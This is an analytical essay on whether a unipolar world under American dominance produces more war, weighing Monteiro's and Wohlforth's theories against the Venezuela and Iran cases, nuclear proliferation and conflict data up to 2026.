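China and Russia did not fight for Maduro, but they supported the request for an emergency meeting of the Security Council, according to Security Council Report's *Venezuela* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. allies and adversaries use U.N. meeting to critique Venezuela intervention* (2026) reports that both groups criticised the operation there. The United States still kept Maduro in custody. Whatever China's rank in 2026, Washington could again act far from East Asia without much fear of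 Chinese forces, as Monteiro had observed of Afghanistan and Iraq.

American aims in Venezuela look like offensive dominance. UN Secretary-General Guterres (2026) quoted President Trump as saying that the United States would "run the country" for a time. The American ambassador told the Security Council that the world's largest energy reserves could not remain "under the control of adversaries of the United States", according to the United Nations' *UN / VENEZUELA UNITED STATES* (2026).

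The United States then dealt with Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) reports that Trump warned her she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. By August, American pressure had apparently given Washington control of Venezuela's oil sales and their proceeds and reduced the country's ties to Cuba and Iran. In Monteiro's terms, the United States had forced a recalcitrant minor power to accommodate it.

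This outcome fits the path in which a unipole makes demands that a government can't safely accept better than it fits the preventive war of the two-period example. The official justification concerned drugs and terrorism, and no large shift in military power was in prospect. The first Trump administration had imposed sanctions on Venezuela's state oil company in 2019 to persuade Maduro to give up power. A ruler can hand back a piece of territory and stay in office, but he can't partly meet a demand that he leave.

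Local rivalry is a weaker link between the case and Monteiro's theory. Maduro had threatened to take the Essequibo region from neighbouring Guyana by force, and successive American governments had backed Guyana. The theory would predict some hostility between the United States and Venezuela from that alone. But American officials did not cite the border dispute to justify the capture, and the two countries' quarrel had many other causes, including ideology and oil.

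There are also two reasons to be cautious about counting Venezuela as support for the theory. First, the United States invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983, during the Cold War, so a small country close to the United States could be exposed even when another superpower existed. Second, Monteiro predicted wars, and the operation may not count as one. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee presents the position that it was law enforcement and that there was no war against Venezuela. The death toll matters more than that label, because the data set Monteiro uses normally requires at least 1,000 battle deaths for a war between states. An operation like this can remove a government in a few hours without being counted.

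### Permission and cause

Wohlforth holds that unipolarity permits such wars but does not dictate them. If so, a sole superpower could learn to stop fighting them. He pointed out that after the bloodshed of Korea and Vietnam, Washington moved away from direct intervention towards proxy wars and covert operations, even though the world was still bipolar. He hoped that bad memories of Iraq might have a similar effect.

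Wohlforth also wanted a comparison with other systems, using cases as similar as possible except for the number of great powers. The lack of a great-power sponsor matters only if sponsors would otherwise have made weak states safer or wars less frequent, and he doubted that they reliably do. Great powers often fail to protect their allies, as Monteiro acknowledges. Their alliances can also spread or prolong a war, and many scholars think superpower rivalry made regional conflicts during the Cold War far deadlier.

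In the 2015 roundtable, Monteiro answered a related objection from Michael Beckley, but not this review. Beckley argued that strong states have always struggled to reassure weak enemies, and that a unipole has less reason than other great powers to attack them. When superpowers compete, a defiant small country anywhere could seem important because losing it might help the other side. A unipole has no rival who would benefit, so it can more easily ignore the small country.

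In his reply, Monteiro agreed that such problems exist in every system but argued that unipolarity makes them worse. A weak state without a possible sponsor gains more from nuclear weapons, so its promise not to build them is harder to believe. The unipole runs no risk of war with a sponsor, so its promise not to attack is also less credible. In the two-period example, a sponsor's possible involvement might raise the unipole's expected losses from fighting now from 0.1 to 0.3. An immediate attack would then yield 1.5 and waiting could still yield 1.6, so the unipole would hold back.

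This answers part of Beckley's argument by identifying something that changes when the last rival disappears, but it doesn't answer his point about interests. In the example, less interest in the dispute would mean less to gain from winning, and if the gain is small enough, even a war with few losses isn't worth fighting. Whether unipolarity produces more of these wars depends on whether the losses from attacking shrink faster than the unipole's reasons to attack, and Monteiro's theory does not show which shrinks faster.

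He was fairly modest about the evidence. He said that his mechanism for preventive wars against states seeking nuclear weapons explained one of the major American conflicts since the Cold War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He asked whether one war in a quarter of a century was a lot, and answered that he had not set out to show that unipolarity was more warlike than other systems. He wanted to identify ways it could lead to war and to challenge the belief that a preponderance of power clearly promotes peace.

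Layne offered a simpler explanation in the same roundtable. He thought a state without a rival would be tempted into military adventures and would beat up small countries to impress larger ones. Monteiro objected that even a very powerful state would rather get concessions without fighting, so an explanation of war also has to cover why the weak state refuses. That is a good reason to think Layne's explanation is incomplete. But in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Venezuela, Washington or its allies made demands when there was no arming programme or foreign conquest to reverse, and temptation may explain some of those demands better than fear of a weak state's future strength.

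The best-supported part of Monteiro's theory is therefore that weak states lack a great-power sponsor. No other great power fought for the weak state in any of the four cases, and direct evidence from Iraq and Serbia shows that leaders had hoped for or missed outside protection. The lack of a sponsor is close to what Wohlforth meant by permission. These wars give less support to Monteiro's stronger claim that unipolarity itself pushes weak states and the unipole into conflict.

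Wohlforth hoped that the United States would learn from Iraq, and the result has been mixed. In Venezuela, Washington left much of the existing government in place and did not try to occupy and rebuild the country. It seems to have learned to avoid a long counterinsurgency, but a future president may find it easier to use force if removing a hostile leader no longer means fighting one.

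## Nuclear weapons as a weak state's protection

A weak state with no protector can try to protect itself with nuclear weapons. Buying more tanks and aircraft will not help it much, because the unipole can outspend it many times over. But with nuclear weapons, a state can deter an attack even if it has no hope of winning the war. It only has to convince the unipole that it could still destroy a city or two after the unipole struck first.

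On Monteiro's definitions, a recalcitrant minor power becomes a major power if it builds a nuclear force that can survive an attack. Such a force gives it a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In practice, a small or poor country has no other way to become a major power.

A weak state's ability to retaliate depends on its weapons surviving an attack. Suppose an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each weapon. A state with one weapon then has a 10 percent chance of being able to retaliate. A state with ten has about a 65 percent chance that at least one survives, and few governments would try to overthrow another at those odds. Hiding or moving the weapons further improves their odds of survival, unless the attacker gets better at finding them.

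Monteiro argues that a unipole objects partly because its loss of leverage over such a state would be almost irreversible. If an arms race followed in the region, the unipole would have to spend more on its own forces or accept a smaller lead. He also thinks a defiant new major power could be the start of a wider attempt to balance against the unipole.

American opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons is older than unipolarity. Debs and Monteiro (2016) recall in *Nuclear Politics* that senior American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb in 1949, and considered a strike on China's programme in the 1960s. Washington has also threatened to abandon allies that wanted their own nuclear weapons. The end of the Cold War made it easier for the United States to act on this opposition.

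### The years before the weapon works

A state that wants a nuclear deterrent has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, build a working device, make it small enough to deliver, and then build enough weapons that some would survive an attack. This can take decades, and for most of that time the programme adds nothing to the state's defences. The unipole can often see the work long before the weapons are ready, which gives it a growing reason to attack while the programme still does little to deter it.

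The state could try to hide the programme and announce the weapons only when they are finished. Debs and Monteiro write that no state facing a credible threat of attack has ever managed this, and they think modern surveillance and inspections make success very unlikely. The state could also stop just short of a weapon and hope that the unipole will tolerate a programme even if it would not tolerate a bomb. North Korea did roughly this in the 1990s, and Iran did it for much longer. Stopping short gives a state something to bargain with but keeps it in the dangerous period indefinitely.

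### Who wants the bomb and who can get it

Debs and Monteiro first set out their account of when states acquire nuclear weapons in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) and expanded it in the later book. A state gets the bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if the security it would gain, *B*, is worth more than the cost of the programme, *K* (*B* > *K*). It has the opportunity if its adversaries would lose more by attacking to stop it, *W*, than by letting it succeed, *L* (*W* > *L*).

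Weakness affects both conditions. A weak state facing a dangerous enemy has the most to gain from a nuclear deterrent, so *B* is large. But such a state is also easy to attack, so *W* is small. Many weak states therefore have a strong desire for nuclear weapons but cannot get them.

An ally that reliably protects everything a state cares about removes its reason to build nuclear weapons. If the ally protects only some of those things, or might end the alliance, the state may still want a bomb, and the ally's protection may deter others from attacking while the state builds one.

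| Position of the state | Willing? | Has the opportunity? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces no serious threat | No | Depends on its strength and allies | Brazil |
| Threatened and strong, with no ally | Yes | Yes | Soviet Union |
| Threatened and weak, with no ally | Yes | No | Iraq |
| Threatened, with an ally it can fully rely on | No | Often | Japan |
| Threatened and weak, with an ally it can only partly rely on | Yes | Yes | Pakistan |

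Debs and Monteiro say that nuclear weapons may be the weapons of the weak, but that "the weak (and unprotected) cannot get them." They find no case of a relatively weak state acquiring them without a nuclear-armed ally committed to retaliating if its programme were attacked.

This helps explain why the bomb has spread so slowly under unipolarity. America's enemies mostly lack a nuclear-armed patron and risk attack if they try to build nuclear weapons, while its allies mostly trust its protection. The theory also implies that an American withdrawal could create new nuclear states among those allies. Washington can stop a weak ally from building the bomb by threatening to abandon it, but an ally strong enough to deter its own enemies could build one anyway, and would be more willing to if it lost American protection.

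The theory is difficult to apply because "strong" and "reliable" are matters of judgement. If a weak state gets the bomb, it is easy to conclude afterwards that its ally was strong enough to deter an attack but not reliable enough to trust. Debs and Monteiro's category of states with loose allies covers very different relationships. It includes Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea, which all got the bomb, and Sweden and Taiwan, which did not.

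### Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Iraq is the clearest example of a state that wanted the bomb and could not get it. According to Monteiro, Saddam Hussein reluctantly stopped his nuclear programme when the sanctions that followed the 1991 war made it impossible to get the materials and technology. By 2003 he had no programme left, but the American government was convinced that he would soon have nuclear weapons.

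Saddam refused to back down even when an invasion was imminent. He seems to have expected France or Russia to prevent the war or, if they failed, Iraqi forces to inflict enough losses to turn the American public against it. France, Russia and China opposed the invasion at the United Nations but did little to stop it. The American-led coalition overthrew him in three weeks. Iraq faced a preventive war even though it was not close to having a nuclear deterrent. Washington also wanted a friendlier government in Baghdad, so fear of an Iraqi bomb only partly explains the war.

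In December 2003 the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had bought centrifuge equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was still far from a working bomb. The invasion of Iraq probably made Gaddafi more afraid of being attacked, which fits Debs and Monteiro's logic. But Libya had offered to discuss its weapons before the invasion began, and Gaddafi also badly wanted to escape sanctions. That motive fits the political scientist Etel Solingen's rival theory that rulers who want trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons.

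In 2011 a rebellion broke out against Gaddafi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his forces for months, and rebels killed him that October. The old weapons programme was not NATO's reason for intervening, and the governments that negotiated its end could not have foreseen the uprising. But other rulers could see that disarming had not protected Gaddafi when Western policy changed. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack.

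When Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme, he lost only a small chance of a deterrent, which is less than people sometimes suggest. If he had kept the programme, he might still have had no bomb by 2011, and his enemies might have attacked the programme before then. North Korea's leaders were much closer to having a deterrent, so they had more to lose by disarming.

North Korea's nuclear programme dates from the 1960s. Debs and Monteiro write that it brought President Clinton to the brink of war in 1994. Monteiro thinks North Korea avoided openly building a bomb for the rest of that decade because it understood the danger of a preventive attack. In 2002 President Bush called North Korea, Iraq and Iran part of an "axis of evil". Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told American officials that their country had nuclear weapons. North Korea tested one in 2006, and the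 United States has not attacked the country.

North Korea was poorer than Iraq, but it had other advantages that help explain its success. It had enough artillery near the border to do terrible damage to Seoul, the South Korean capital, in any war. It also borders China, which had fought the United States in Korea in 1950. The artillery and the border with China made *W* much larger for the United States than it was in Iraq. In 2003 the United States was also fighting in Iraq, which made a second war harder to fight.

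North Korea's alliance with China also qualifies Monteiro's claim that major powers make poor substitutes for a great-power sponsor. Their limited ability to send forces abroad matters much less when the weak state borders them. China could protect North Korea in a way that Russia could not protect Serbia, and a weak state's security may depend heavily on its neighbours.

### The attacks on Iran

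Monteiro wrote in 2011 that Iran would probably keep pursuing a nuclear capability while trying to avoid an attack, and that the United States would probably oppose it, by force if necessary. He also noted that Israel might act instead, and both Israel and the United States eventually attacked Iran.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities and killing nuclear scientists and senior commanders. It called the attacks "pre-emptive" and said Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon, according to a House of Commons Library briefing reposted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Iran said its programme was peaceful and fired ballistic missiles at Israel. On 22 June the United States joined the attacks, striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, as BASIC's *US and Israeli strikes on Iran* (2025) records.

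The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, but Iran has never said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Another plant may have escaped the bombing. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

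The second war began on 28 February 2026, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel said they wanted to change Iran's regime and target its nuclear and missile programmes. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil.

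This war seems to have done less damage to the nuclear programme than the first. CFR's *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* reports some damage to one nuclear site, but no confirmed evidence of major damage to the nuclear facilities as a whole. Much of what the attackers knew about had already been hit in 2025.

The two sides agreed to a conditional ceasefire on 8 April and an initial deal in June. Under its draft terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, 2026, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*). But by August fighting had resumed and there were no talks on ending it, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

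Negotiations had restarted by early November (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*), but Iran's security chief repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Murphy reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran still had no known nuclear weapon and denied developing one.

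### Whether the wars made an Iranian bomb more likely

The wars probably made Iran more willing to build a bomb. Its enemies attacked it twice in nine months, and the second time they openly sought to replace its government, which is the kind of attack a nuclear force is best at deterring. Darya Dolzikova, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, suggested in the institute's *Iran and Nuclear* that Iran might decide building a weapon was the only way to prevent more attacks.

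Iran also has little reason to trust a deal. It accepted limits on its programme in 2015, and the United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018 even though Iran was complying. The February attack came during further talks. RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026), published the same day, argued that the attack reinforced the impression that Washington had no clear strategy for resolving its concerns about the programme.

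Khamenei's death could move Iran toward or away from nuclear weapons. Monteiro describes him as pro-nuclear compared with his predecessor, but he also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. His successor may feel less bound by that ruling.

It is harder to tell what happened to Iran's opportunity. Iran lost its main enrichment plants, and its enemies have shown that they will attack, which makes their threats more credible. But the second war was very expensive for the United States and disrupted the world's oil supply, which may make a third attack less attractive. If Iran's leaders conclude that closing the strait deters attack well enough, they may also feel less need for a bomb.

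The missing uranium and the lack of inspections make the situation more dangerous. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Iran is keeping inspectors out to hide work on a weapon, to preserve something to bargain with, or because it fears their findings would help its enemies choose targets. That uncertainty could lead to another attack even if Iran is not building a weapon, as Debs and Monteiro's earlier work on preventive war would predict.

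Their theory broadly fits the Iranian case. Iran was much weaker than the United States, no major power fought for it, and its enemies attacked before it had a weapon. The theory explains the timing less well, because the world had known about the secret parts of Iran's programme since 2002. One plausible explanation is that Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, in 2024, which left Iran fewer ways to retaliate. Israel's role also suggests that both a local rivalry and Iran's quarrel with the unipole drove the conflict.

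### Why so few states have tried

Debs and Monteiro count ten states that have built nuclear weapons. Eight did so between 1945 and 1989, about one every five or six years. They list only Pakistan and North Korea after that, and Pakistan's placement is doubtful because it apparently had a weapon before the Cold War ended, although it first tested one in 1998. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, because South Africa dismantled its arsenal. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s.

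This slow pace fits Debs and Monteiro's theory of who can get the bomb, but it is harder to reconcile with Monteiro's claim that unipolarity makes weak states want one. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Beckley objected that no state had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991 and that all the recalcitrant states in Monteiro's account had begun theirs during the Cold War. He thinks states seek the bomb mainly because of local threats, which exist however many great powers there are.

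Syria may be an exception. In 2007 Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. But one or two exceptions would not mean that many states were rushing to get nuclear weapons.

Monteiro could reply that fear of attack stops weak states from starting programmes as well as from finishing them. If so, many states may want the bomb without leaving any evidence of it. This is possible, but it would make the theory hard to test, because a lack of programmes could mean that weak states feel safe or that they are too frightened to try. It would also mean that the unipole's threats often prevent the wars Monteiro expects, though the weak states would stay vulnerable.

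Existing programmes support Monteiro's argument better. A state may start enriching uranium because of a neighbour and continue because of the unipole. Monteiro argues that Iran's programme gained momentum after the Cold War mainly because of the growing American presence in the region, although the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 also contributed. Unipolarity may therefore have done more to keep old programmes going than to start new ones.

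### Would more nuclear states mean more peace?

If a nuclear arsenal protects a weak state from the sole superpower, the spread of nuclear weapons might eventually end the wars Monteiro describes. Monteiro attributes this view to the historian Campbell Craig, who wrote *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* (2009). As Monteiro summarises it, weak states have strong incentives to get the bomb, enough of them will succeed, and the result will be a peaceful unipolar world.

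Craig is less optimistic. In the 2009 article, he argued that the danger of nuclear war undermines the case for indefinite American preponderance, and that attempts to solve the problem of anarchy tend to point towards a world state. In an interview with E-IR, an international relations website, he agreed that a small arsenal can deter American coercion. But he doubted that deterrence could last forever, and thought accidental nuclear use more likely than deliberate use.

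Monteiro answers that the argument overlooks what happens while the weapons are spreading. Each weak state must go through years when its weapons don't yet work and the unipole has a reason to attack it. Iraq and Iran both suffered such attacks before they had a bomb. The unipole would also have more reason to stop the next state if it expected others to follow.

Wars might also continue after the weapons had spread. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Each could deter an attack on its survival, but that did not settle their dispute over territory. John Glenn makes a related objection to Craig in *The flawed logic of a MAD man* (2011), arguing that nuclear weapons may secure a state's own territory, but that states still balance with conventional forces to protect their wider interests. A nuclear-armed Iran, for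 example, would be much harder to invade, but it could still fight over shipping or over its allies in Lebanon and Yemen.

If nearly every weak state got a survivable arsenal, the unipole would have few places left where it could safely use its conventional forces. Monteiro notes that the world might then no longer count as unipolar, even if the strongest state still had by far the best army and navy.

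## How much war there was after 1991

Monteiro and Wohlforth also disagree about whether the world as a whole had more war under unipolarity than before. We can't answer that from the causes of individual American wars.

### The years great powers spent at war

Monteiro took his figures from the Correlates of War project's widely used data set of wars since 1816. For each kind of system, he calculated the share of time great powers spent fighting other states, measured in great-power years (one great power for one year). Britain accounts for 130 of these years before 1946 and Japan for 51, while the United States accounts for all 22 unipolar years.

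| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Unipolarity is by far the most warlike system on both of Monteiro's rates. The last row, which is not Monteiro's, divides the same wars by calendar years, and on that measure multipolarity is the most warlike.

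The ranking changes because there were about six great powers at a time before 1946. If six great powers took turns fighting, one each year, some great power would always be at war, but only 17 percent of great-power years would be war years. A lone great power that fought every other year would score 50 percent, even though half of all years would have no war involving a great power. Monteiro's rates are useful for judging how often a typical great power fights, but wars per calendar year are a better guide to how often the world sees such a war. Bipolarity has the lowest rate by either measure, though its figures rest on only three wars.

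The war-year counts also seem to include American wars against insurgents but leave out the Soviet one in Afghanistan. The 13 American war years match 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011, and in most of those the United States was fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro's 14 bipolar war years must leave out the Soviet war, which lasted from 1980 to 1989, because Korea and Vietnam alone account for 13 of them. The Correlates of War project reserves the term "inter-state war" for wars between recognised states. A chronology on the website OnWar.com, *Extra-State Wars*, lists the Soviet war and the Afghan and Iraqi insurgencies separately from inter-state wars.

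If we leave out the insurgencies under unipolarity too, the United States was at war with another state in 4 of the 22 years, or 18 percent, the same as under multipolarity. If we add the Soviet war instead, the bipolar figure rises to 27 percent. Adding the colonial wars of Britain and France would also raise the multipolar figure.

Whether we count insurgencies matters just as much if we extend the count to 2026. If we include Afghanistan until the American withdrawal in 2021 and both wars with Iran, the United States was at war in about two-thirds of the years since 1990. That share falls to about a sixth if we leave out the insurgencies.

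### The most peaceful period on record?

In his 2012 review, Wohlforth called Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He thought that by almost any other measure, the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. His examples were the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war in a given year, and the burden of military spending. He thought the best measure might be the chance that any individual would die in organised violence.

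He had good evidence at the time. Cato Unbound's *A More Secure World?* (2011) reports just over six international conflicts a year in the 1950s, including wars against colonial rule, and fewer than one a year in the 2000s. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), the political scientist Dan Reiter found no war between states from 2003 to 2020, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. The world had not gone that long without a war between states since before Napoleon.

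But international conflict had been declining since the 1950s, so unipolarity can't explain the whole decline. Some of it came from the end of the European empires, which left fewer colonial wars. Monteiro accepts that wars may have become less lethal since the Cold War, but he thinks it is hard to tell how much polarity contributed. The United States had also chosen to build an expensive, heavily equipped military that keeps casualties down.

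Wohlforth's measures also depend on their denominators. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) warns that some common ways of adjusting the figures produce a decline almost automatically. One is to divide the number of wars by the pairs of states that could fight. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and 190 states make 17,955, so the same number of wars would look almost fifteen times rarer. Another is to divide deaths by world population, which assumes that population growth in Canada should make a war in Yemen deadlier.

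Dividing war deaths by population is still the right way to answer Wohlforth's preferred question of how likely a person is to die in war. But that risk can fall simply because the population has grown, even if states are as ready to fight as before.

### The rise since 2020

Wohlforth was writing near the low point. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, counts deaths in wars between states, civil wars, fighting between armed groups, and deliberate attacks on civilians. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) reports almost 75,600 deaths for 2019, the fewest since 2011. Deaths rose to 310,000 in 2022, largely because of the civil war in Ethiopia's Tigray region and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They fell to 154,000 in 2023, according to *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues).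 The program counted about 187,000 in 2024 and 244,600 in 2025.

The number of conflicts rose too. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) counts 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, up from 59 the year before. *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars, the most since 1992. The program defines a war as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people in battle. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record, though the program includes any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

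Siri Aas Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo report based on the Uppsala data, finds more battle deaths in the last five years than in the previous twenty. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and war, gives somewhat different figures in *Global trends in armed conflict*, with six conflicts between states in 2025 and a small fall in total deaths, from 249,000 in 2024 to 238,000. The sources disagree about whether 2025 was deadlier than 2024, but both find it far deadlier than 2019.

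Wohlforth's claim holds up better when measured by an individual's risk of dying in war. The Uppsala total for 2025 is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, well below the rates of the early 1950s.

The eight conflicts between states are worth sorting by Monteiro's ranks, because he and Wohlforth make different predictions for each. Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, names them all:

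| Ranks of the two sides | Conflicts in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unipole and minor power | United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis |
| Two major powers | India and Pakistan |
| Major power and minor power | Russia and Ukraine; Israel and Iran; Israel and Syria; Israel and Yemen; Pakistan and Afghanistan |
| Two minor powers | Thailand and Cambodia |

The United States also joined Israel's attack on Iran. Even so, most of these conflicts were not mainly between the unipole and a weak state that defied it. Five were between a major and a minor power, a kind of conflict Monteiro expected especially if the unipole withdrew. But the United States had not withdrawn from the Middle East, where three of the five took place. Its ally Israel did much of the fighting, which suggests that an engaged unipole does not always restrain its allies.

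The war in Ukraine killed about 94,700 people in 2025, or 62 percent of battle deaths worldwide. Global Issues' *Military Conflicts at Historic High as US Signals Retreat from World Stage* (2025) gives an estimate of 76,000 for 2024. A war this deadly is hard to reconcile with the idea of an unusually peaceful era. It does not contradict Wohlforth's central claim, however, because Russia attacked a country the United States had no treaty obligation to defend, and American and Russian forces have not fought each other.

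Russia's invasion of Ukraine also fits Wohlforth's warning that the leading state's advantages matter only if it is engaged. President Biden had threatened sanctions but ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Russia could therefore expect the United States to send Ukraine weapons and money but not to join the fighting.

The Uppsala researchers write that the record number of conflicts "lends credence" to the view that the American-led order is ending. But Therése Pettersson, one of the researchers, told Bartlett that their data could not show that particular American policies directly caused the increase in 2025. She also pointed out that the rise in interstate conflict began before the second Trump administration. Rustad says the trend continued in 2026 with the American war on Iran. That war fits Monteiro's theory better than most of the 2025 conflicts.

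### India and Pakistan

When Monteiro wrote his article, he knew of one war between major powers under unipolarity, the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. In May, India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed into the Kargil sector of Indian-controlled Kashmir. In early July, after NATO had stopped bombing Yugoslavia, President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, and Pakistan withdrew later that month.

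Monteiro says his theory would have predicted the timing of Pakistan's operation, because the United States was busy in Kosovo. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. He acknowledges in a footnote that Pakistan had been planning such an operation for years and that the timing may have been a coincidence. Indian troops also used to leave some of their high mountain posts in winter, which gave Pakistan a chance to occupy them before the snow melted, regardless of events in Europe.

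Clinton's intervention is better evidence for Wohlforth, who expected the leading state to calm quarrels among the other strong states. Reiter credits American mediation with helping to limit escalation in South Asia in 1999 and 2002, though in 1999 the United States helped end a war it had not prevented.

The two countries fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there on 7 May, and the two sides exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. President Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, but India said the two countries had arranged it directly.

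The United States was not fighting a large war at the time, so American distraction is a poor explanation for this round of fighting. The death toll was far below 1,000, so the fighting would not count as a war in Monteiro's tables. A data set with that threshold can leave out the kind of clash that worries people most, a small one between two states that could destroy each other's cities.

Before 1990, the only open fighting between two nuclear-armed states was on the Soviet-Chinese border in 1969. There have been two such episodes since 1990, which does not suggest that unipolarity has made these clashes rarer. But both were between India and Pakistan, whose conflict over Kashmir dates from 1947, so they are weak evidence about major powers in general.

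### What 35 quiet years can show

Wohlforth's strongest evidence is that the United States has not fought a major power since 1990, but it did not fight the Soviet Union during the Cold War either. The last war between two great powers on Monteiro's list ended in 1945, more than four decades before unipolarity began.

There has also been only one unipolar system, led by a rich democracy with an ocean on either side. With a single case, nobody can separate the effects of unipolarity from those of American politics or geography. Monteiro thinks the period is too short to test theories like his and Wohlforth's.

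A few decades without a war between the strongest states are weak evidence that unipolarity keeps the peace. Suppose that such wars follow a Poisson process, meaning that they break out at random with the same small chance every year, and that there is one every 25 years on average. The chance of having no such war for *t* years is then *e*^(−*t*/25). For 35 years it is *e*^(−1.4), or about 0.25. So even if unipolarity had no effect, we would see 35 years without such a war about a quarter of the time.

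If unipolarity had halved the danger, to one war every 50 years, the chance of 35 quiet years would be about 0.5. The 35 quiet years we have seen are therefore about twice as likely if unipolarity halves the risk as if it has no effect. This should move a neutral observer modestly towards Wohlforth's view.

Peace among great powers would have to last about 75 years before the chance of it arising by luck fell below 5 percent. The current peace has lasted about 80 years, counting from 1945, so it is harder to attribute to luck. But the United States was the sole great power for less than half of that time.

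The assumption of a constant yearly chance of war may also be too simple. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 followed a power law. Very long gaps are more common under a power law than they would be if the yearly chance were constant, so a long peace would be weaker evidence of a real change.

### Whether war has declined at all

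Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether wars between states had become rarer or smaller since the Second World War. He used the 95 such wars in the Correlates of War data from 1823 to 2003. A new one began every 1.91 years on average, and their timing was consistent with a constant rate. The median war killed about 7,900 people in battle, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), while the Second World War killed over 16 million.

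He defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. This looks like a clear improvement.

Clauset simulated thousands of alternative histories to test whether the relative peace after 1940 could be chance. He kept the real starting dates but drew each war's size at random from all the wars in the period, so the risk of a large war never changed. A stretch at least as long and as peaceful had a 62 percent chance of appearing. He estimated that the pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

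Large wars are so rare that the test could easily miss a moderate improvement, and Clauset says only that a dramatic one is unlikely. His data also include just 14 years of unipolarity, so the result is more useful for challenging confident claims of a lasting peace than for testing Wohlforth's theory.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), but he found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, leaving aside the world wars, the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then suddenly fell by more than half. He found no significant change in how deadly wars were once they had started.

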